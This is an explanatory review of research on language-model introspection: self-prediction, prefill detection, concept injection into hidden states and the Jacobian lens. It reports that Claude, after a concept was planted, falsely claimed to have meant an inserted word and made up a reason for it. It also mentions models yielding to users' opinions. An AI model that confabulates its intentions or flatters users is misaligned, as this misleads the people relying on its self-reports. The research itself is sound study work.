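People who are interrupted can usually say how their sentence was going to end. A language model may be unable to do this, even when its hidden states contain a planned word, because a plan can affect the text without being available for the model to describe.

Three abilities are easy to confuse. A model *uses* a plan if an early representation of a word changes what it writes, as "rabbit" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It *reports* the plan if someone asks what it is going to write and its answer depends on that representation. It *attributes* the plan to itself if it treats the planned word as its own, for example by distinguishing a word it meant to write from one someone else inserted. The rhyme experiments described so far tested only the first ability, because nobody asked the models which word they had planned.

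### Models that predict their own answers

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether models know things about their own behaviour that an observer couldn't learn by watching them. They trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to answer questions about how they would behave in hypothetical cases, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to answer the same questions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour.

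The second model learns from the same evidence about the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better on new questions, it seems to be drawing on something outside that evidence, most likely its own internal processing. This is called privileged access. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour. The researchers also changed how a model behaved after it had learned to predict itself, and its predictions followed the new behaviour.

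A natural explanation is that the model works out its answer to the hypothetical prompt internally, then describes that answer instead of writing it. Self-prediction would then depend on the same kind of early representation as planning. The failures fit this explanation fairly well. The models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, which they could hardly have worked out before answering. They were also no better than other models at predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion.

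Even where this experiment succeeded, the models described what they would write in response to some other prompt, not what they were about to write at that moment.

### Is the advantage introspection?

A reader of the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, which discusses these results, objected on LessWrong that a question about a hypothetical prompt is little more than a rephrasing of the prompt. The reader compared this to splitting a data set in two and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models might agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but the reader argued that this would not make linear regression introspective.

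*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) develops a similar objection. Models tend to be better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most closely. To show privileged access, a model must therefore predict itself better than this similarity would explain. The researchers asked models with no special training about grammar and upcoming words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. They found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

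*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with any method that needs no more computation. GPT-4o may not be the best outsider for predicting Llama, since a slightly different version of Llama might have predicted it much better.

Two later studies are more favourable to Binder and colleagues. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a benchmark with tasks such as predicting a particular word of the model's own upcoming output. It concludes that leading models have privileged access without special training, though success on one task doesn't readily transfer to another. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations often matched the explaining model's own behaviour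 better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain, which is hard to explain by memorisation of training examples alone. But the effect appeared only while the two models behaved similarly, so it doesn't settle the objection about similarity.

### A word that Claude did not choose

Prediction tests don't change anything inside a model, so they can't show which hidden states its answer depends on. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude's rhymes, changed hidden states directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

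The researcher shows Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks which word comes to mind. Before Claude can answer, the researcher inserts a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply, a technique called prefilling. The researcher then asks Claude whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

Claude could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" is an unlikely response. Or it could compare "bread" with what it had been about to say, since the cache still holds its hidden states from before the answer. To test whether Claude uses these earlier states, Lindsey added a vector representing bread to the hidden states at the words of the sentence, before the inserted reply. Lindsey computed this vector by taking the hidden state just before the answer to the prompt "Tell me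 about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words.

With the concept in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it even made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey tested this on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with two main controls:

- **A different word:** In some trials, the planted concept didn't match the inserted word, to check that the change in Claude's answers wasn't just a result of disturbing its hidden states.
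- **A later position:** Planting the matching concept in the follow-up question, after the inserted word, did not have a similar effect.

The effect was significant only in a band of layers slightly over halfway through the model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops in how often they disowned the word, and many other Claude models showed some drop. The comparison uses each model's best result across many layers and five strengths, so small drops may be due to chance. The study presents the rates only in charts.

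Lindsey suggests that attention compares the word Claude appears to have said with a record of what it had expected to say. This check would help even a model that only predicts text, because a surprising word is a clue to what may follow. It could also help an assistant detect words inserted by a user.

However, planting "bread" in the sentence may also change how Claude interprets the sentence. If the sentence now seems related to bread, Claude could accept "bread" as a reasonable response without consulting any earlier intention. In a companion test, Opus 4.1 could often name a planted word and still copy the sentence exactly, so planting a word doesn't necessarily erase the text. But a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with something new. Steering at the end of a poem's first line has the same weakness, since it may change the model's record of the line rather than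 a plan.

Lindsey treats the two strategies as ends of a spectrum, because Claude could draw on anything between the raw words and a finished intention. The experiment shows that Claude's claim to have meant a word can depend on hidden states from before that word. The claim is false in this case, because Claude chose neither the word nor the concept. The experiment doesn't test whether Claude recognises plans it has made itself.

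### How reliable are these reports?

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted thought, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

Attempts to reproduce this in open models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) matched the 20% rate in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed after small changes to the prompt. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that open models may say "yes" because the planted vector distorts their output, not because they have noticed anything. Lindsey had tested for this in Claude by asking unrelated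 questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

A model's denial isn't conclusive either. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its hidden states, though these signs faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works raised its sensitivity to planted concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

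### Does a model check its answer against a plan?

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without planting an artificial concept. They gave it open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sometimes prefilled the start of its answer with words like "Haggis is". After answering, the model had to say whether someone had prefilled its reply. In five subject areas where it could usually detect this, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

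The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, they let the model choose its own topic and then swapped in the cache from a request about a different one. This could make the model wrongly report a prefill in all eight areas they tested. The swaps worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report.

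G. and Lindsey conclude that the states at the user's words store what the model intends to talk about. But the swap also changes what the user seems to have asked. If the request was to describe haggis, "Haggis is" fits no matter who wrote it, while an answer about pizza does not. The model could judge the answer by comparing it with the request, without representing an intention. A better test would keep the request the same and change only the food the model had chosen.

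The study also gives evidence that reacting to a prefill and reporting it are separate abilities. When a prefill departed from the topic the model would probably have chosen, the model became less certain about its next words, even without being asked about prefilling. This uncertainty depended partly on an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was. The part of the cache swap's effect that lay along the directions representing this surprise didn't change the model's verdict, while the rest changed it as much as the full swap did. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Claude Opus 4.5, which often returned to its usual opinion without identifying the inserted text as foreign.

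### Finding words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for finding concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. The tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens. Before applying the model's scoring step to a hidden state, it estimates how that state tends to affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones:

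$$J_{\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{final}}_{t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}^{\ell}_{t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}\mathbf{h}^{\ell})\big)$$

The derivative measures how much a small change in the state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ would change the final state at position $t'$. The researchers average it over positions in 1,000 texts. The second formula rescales the result and uses the model's own scoring matrix, $W_U$, to turn it into a ranking of tokens. Because of the averaging, a high rank for "rabbit" means states like this one tend to make the model say "rabbit" across many contexts, now or later.

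Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, and typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers compare this active set to the "global workspace", which a theory in neuroscience uses to explain how information becomes available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

In one example, the researchers tested a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night", and at the start of the second line the J-lens showed "fight". Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the "fight" and "light" components of its hidden states, the word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

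Both endings rhyme with "night", so a change in how Claude represented the rhyme sound can't explain the result. This is good evidence that Claude used a plan for a particular word, though it comes from one couplet. Maar and colleagues found only weaker effects when they steered Gemma models between two words that rhyme with each other. The exchange in Claude covered every position, so it doesn't show where Claude held the plan, and nobody asked Claude what it was planning.

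The same couplet could be a better test of attribution than the bread experiment. Researchers could let Claude plan "fight", insert a line ending in "light", and ask whether it had intended that ending. Both words fit the first line, so Claude couldn't easily identify the planned one by rereading. If swapping the planned word changed its answer, that would be strong evidence that Claude had checked the line against the plan.

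### Can the model report what the lens finds?

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and replacing it with "Rugby" made Claude answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new item among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. But naming the item is the same as writing the planned word, so this test doesn't distinguish reporting a plan from using it.

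Another test separates them better. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought, and they wrote the opening of its answer, which claimed it had detected one. They then planted a concept such as "lightning" in the hidden states at the user's message. In most trials, Claude named the concept when it had to say what the thought was about, and not before. Claude could therefore report a concept that wasn't simply making it say the word regardless of context. But the researchers had supplied both the concept and the claim to have detected it, so the test doesn't show that Claude can notice a plan of its own.

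These results are also partly circular. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what a model says, so changing them would be expected to change what the model reports. To test whether these directions are special, the researchers split their usual vectors for concepts into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, however, swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The difference is large, but the way the researchers chose the directions makes it likely that the J-lens part would have the larger effect.

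Reasoning tasks provide more independent evidence because the concept isn't itself the answer. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions, replacing the J-lens part of a concept produced the expected new answer 61% of the time, while replacing the remainder did so 28% of the time. So the concepts Claude can report also seem to play an important part in its unspoken reasoning. However, the basic version of the lens covers only words that are single tokens.

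### Using a plan without being able to report it

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that Claude can use information without holding it in a form it can report. Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which required it to keep track of how many characters each line had. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties did not change where it broke the lines.

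When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". The results were similar across 11 passages. A question can therefore make information reportable that wasn't reportable before. If a model correctly names a word it was planning to write, the question may have produced the reportable version of the plan, so the answer alone wouldn't show that this version existed while the model was writing.

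A model can also report information without representing it as its own. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-lens directions, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of other people's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for news. The researchers suggest that the workspace is only weakly tied to the point of view of the assistant, the character Claude is trained to play.

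Training as an assistant does seem to strengthen that tie. After this training, the assistant's reactions appear in the J-lens while Claude is still reading the user's message, and the word "BUT" can appear when someone prefills a reply that goes against its preferences. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that models detect planted concepts best when they are playing the assistant. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect such states with the assistant rather than with the user or anyone else in the text.
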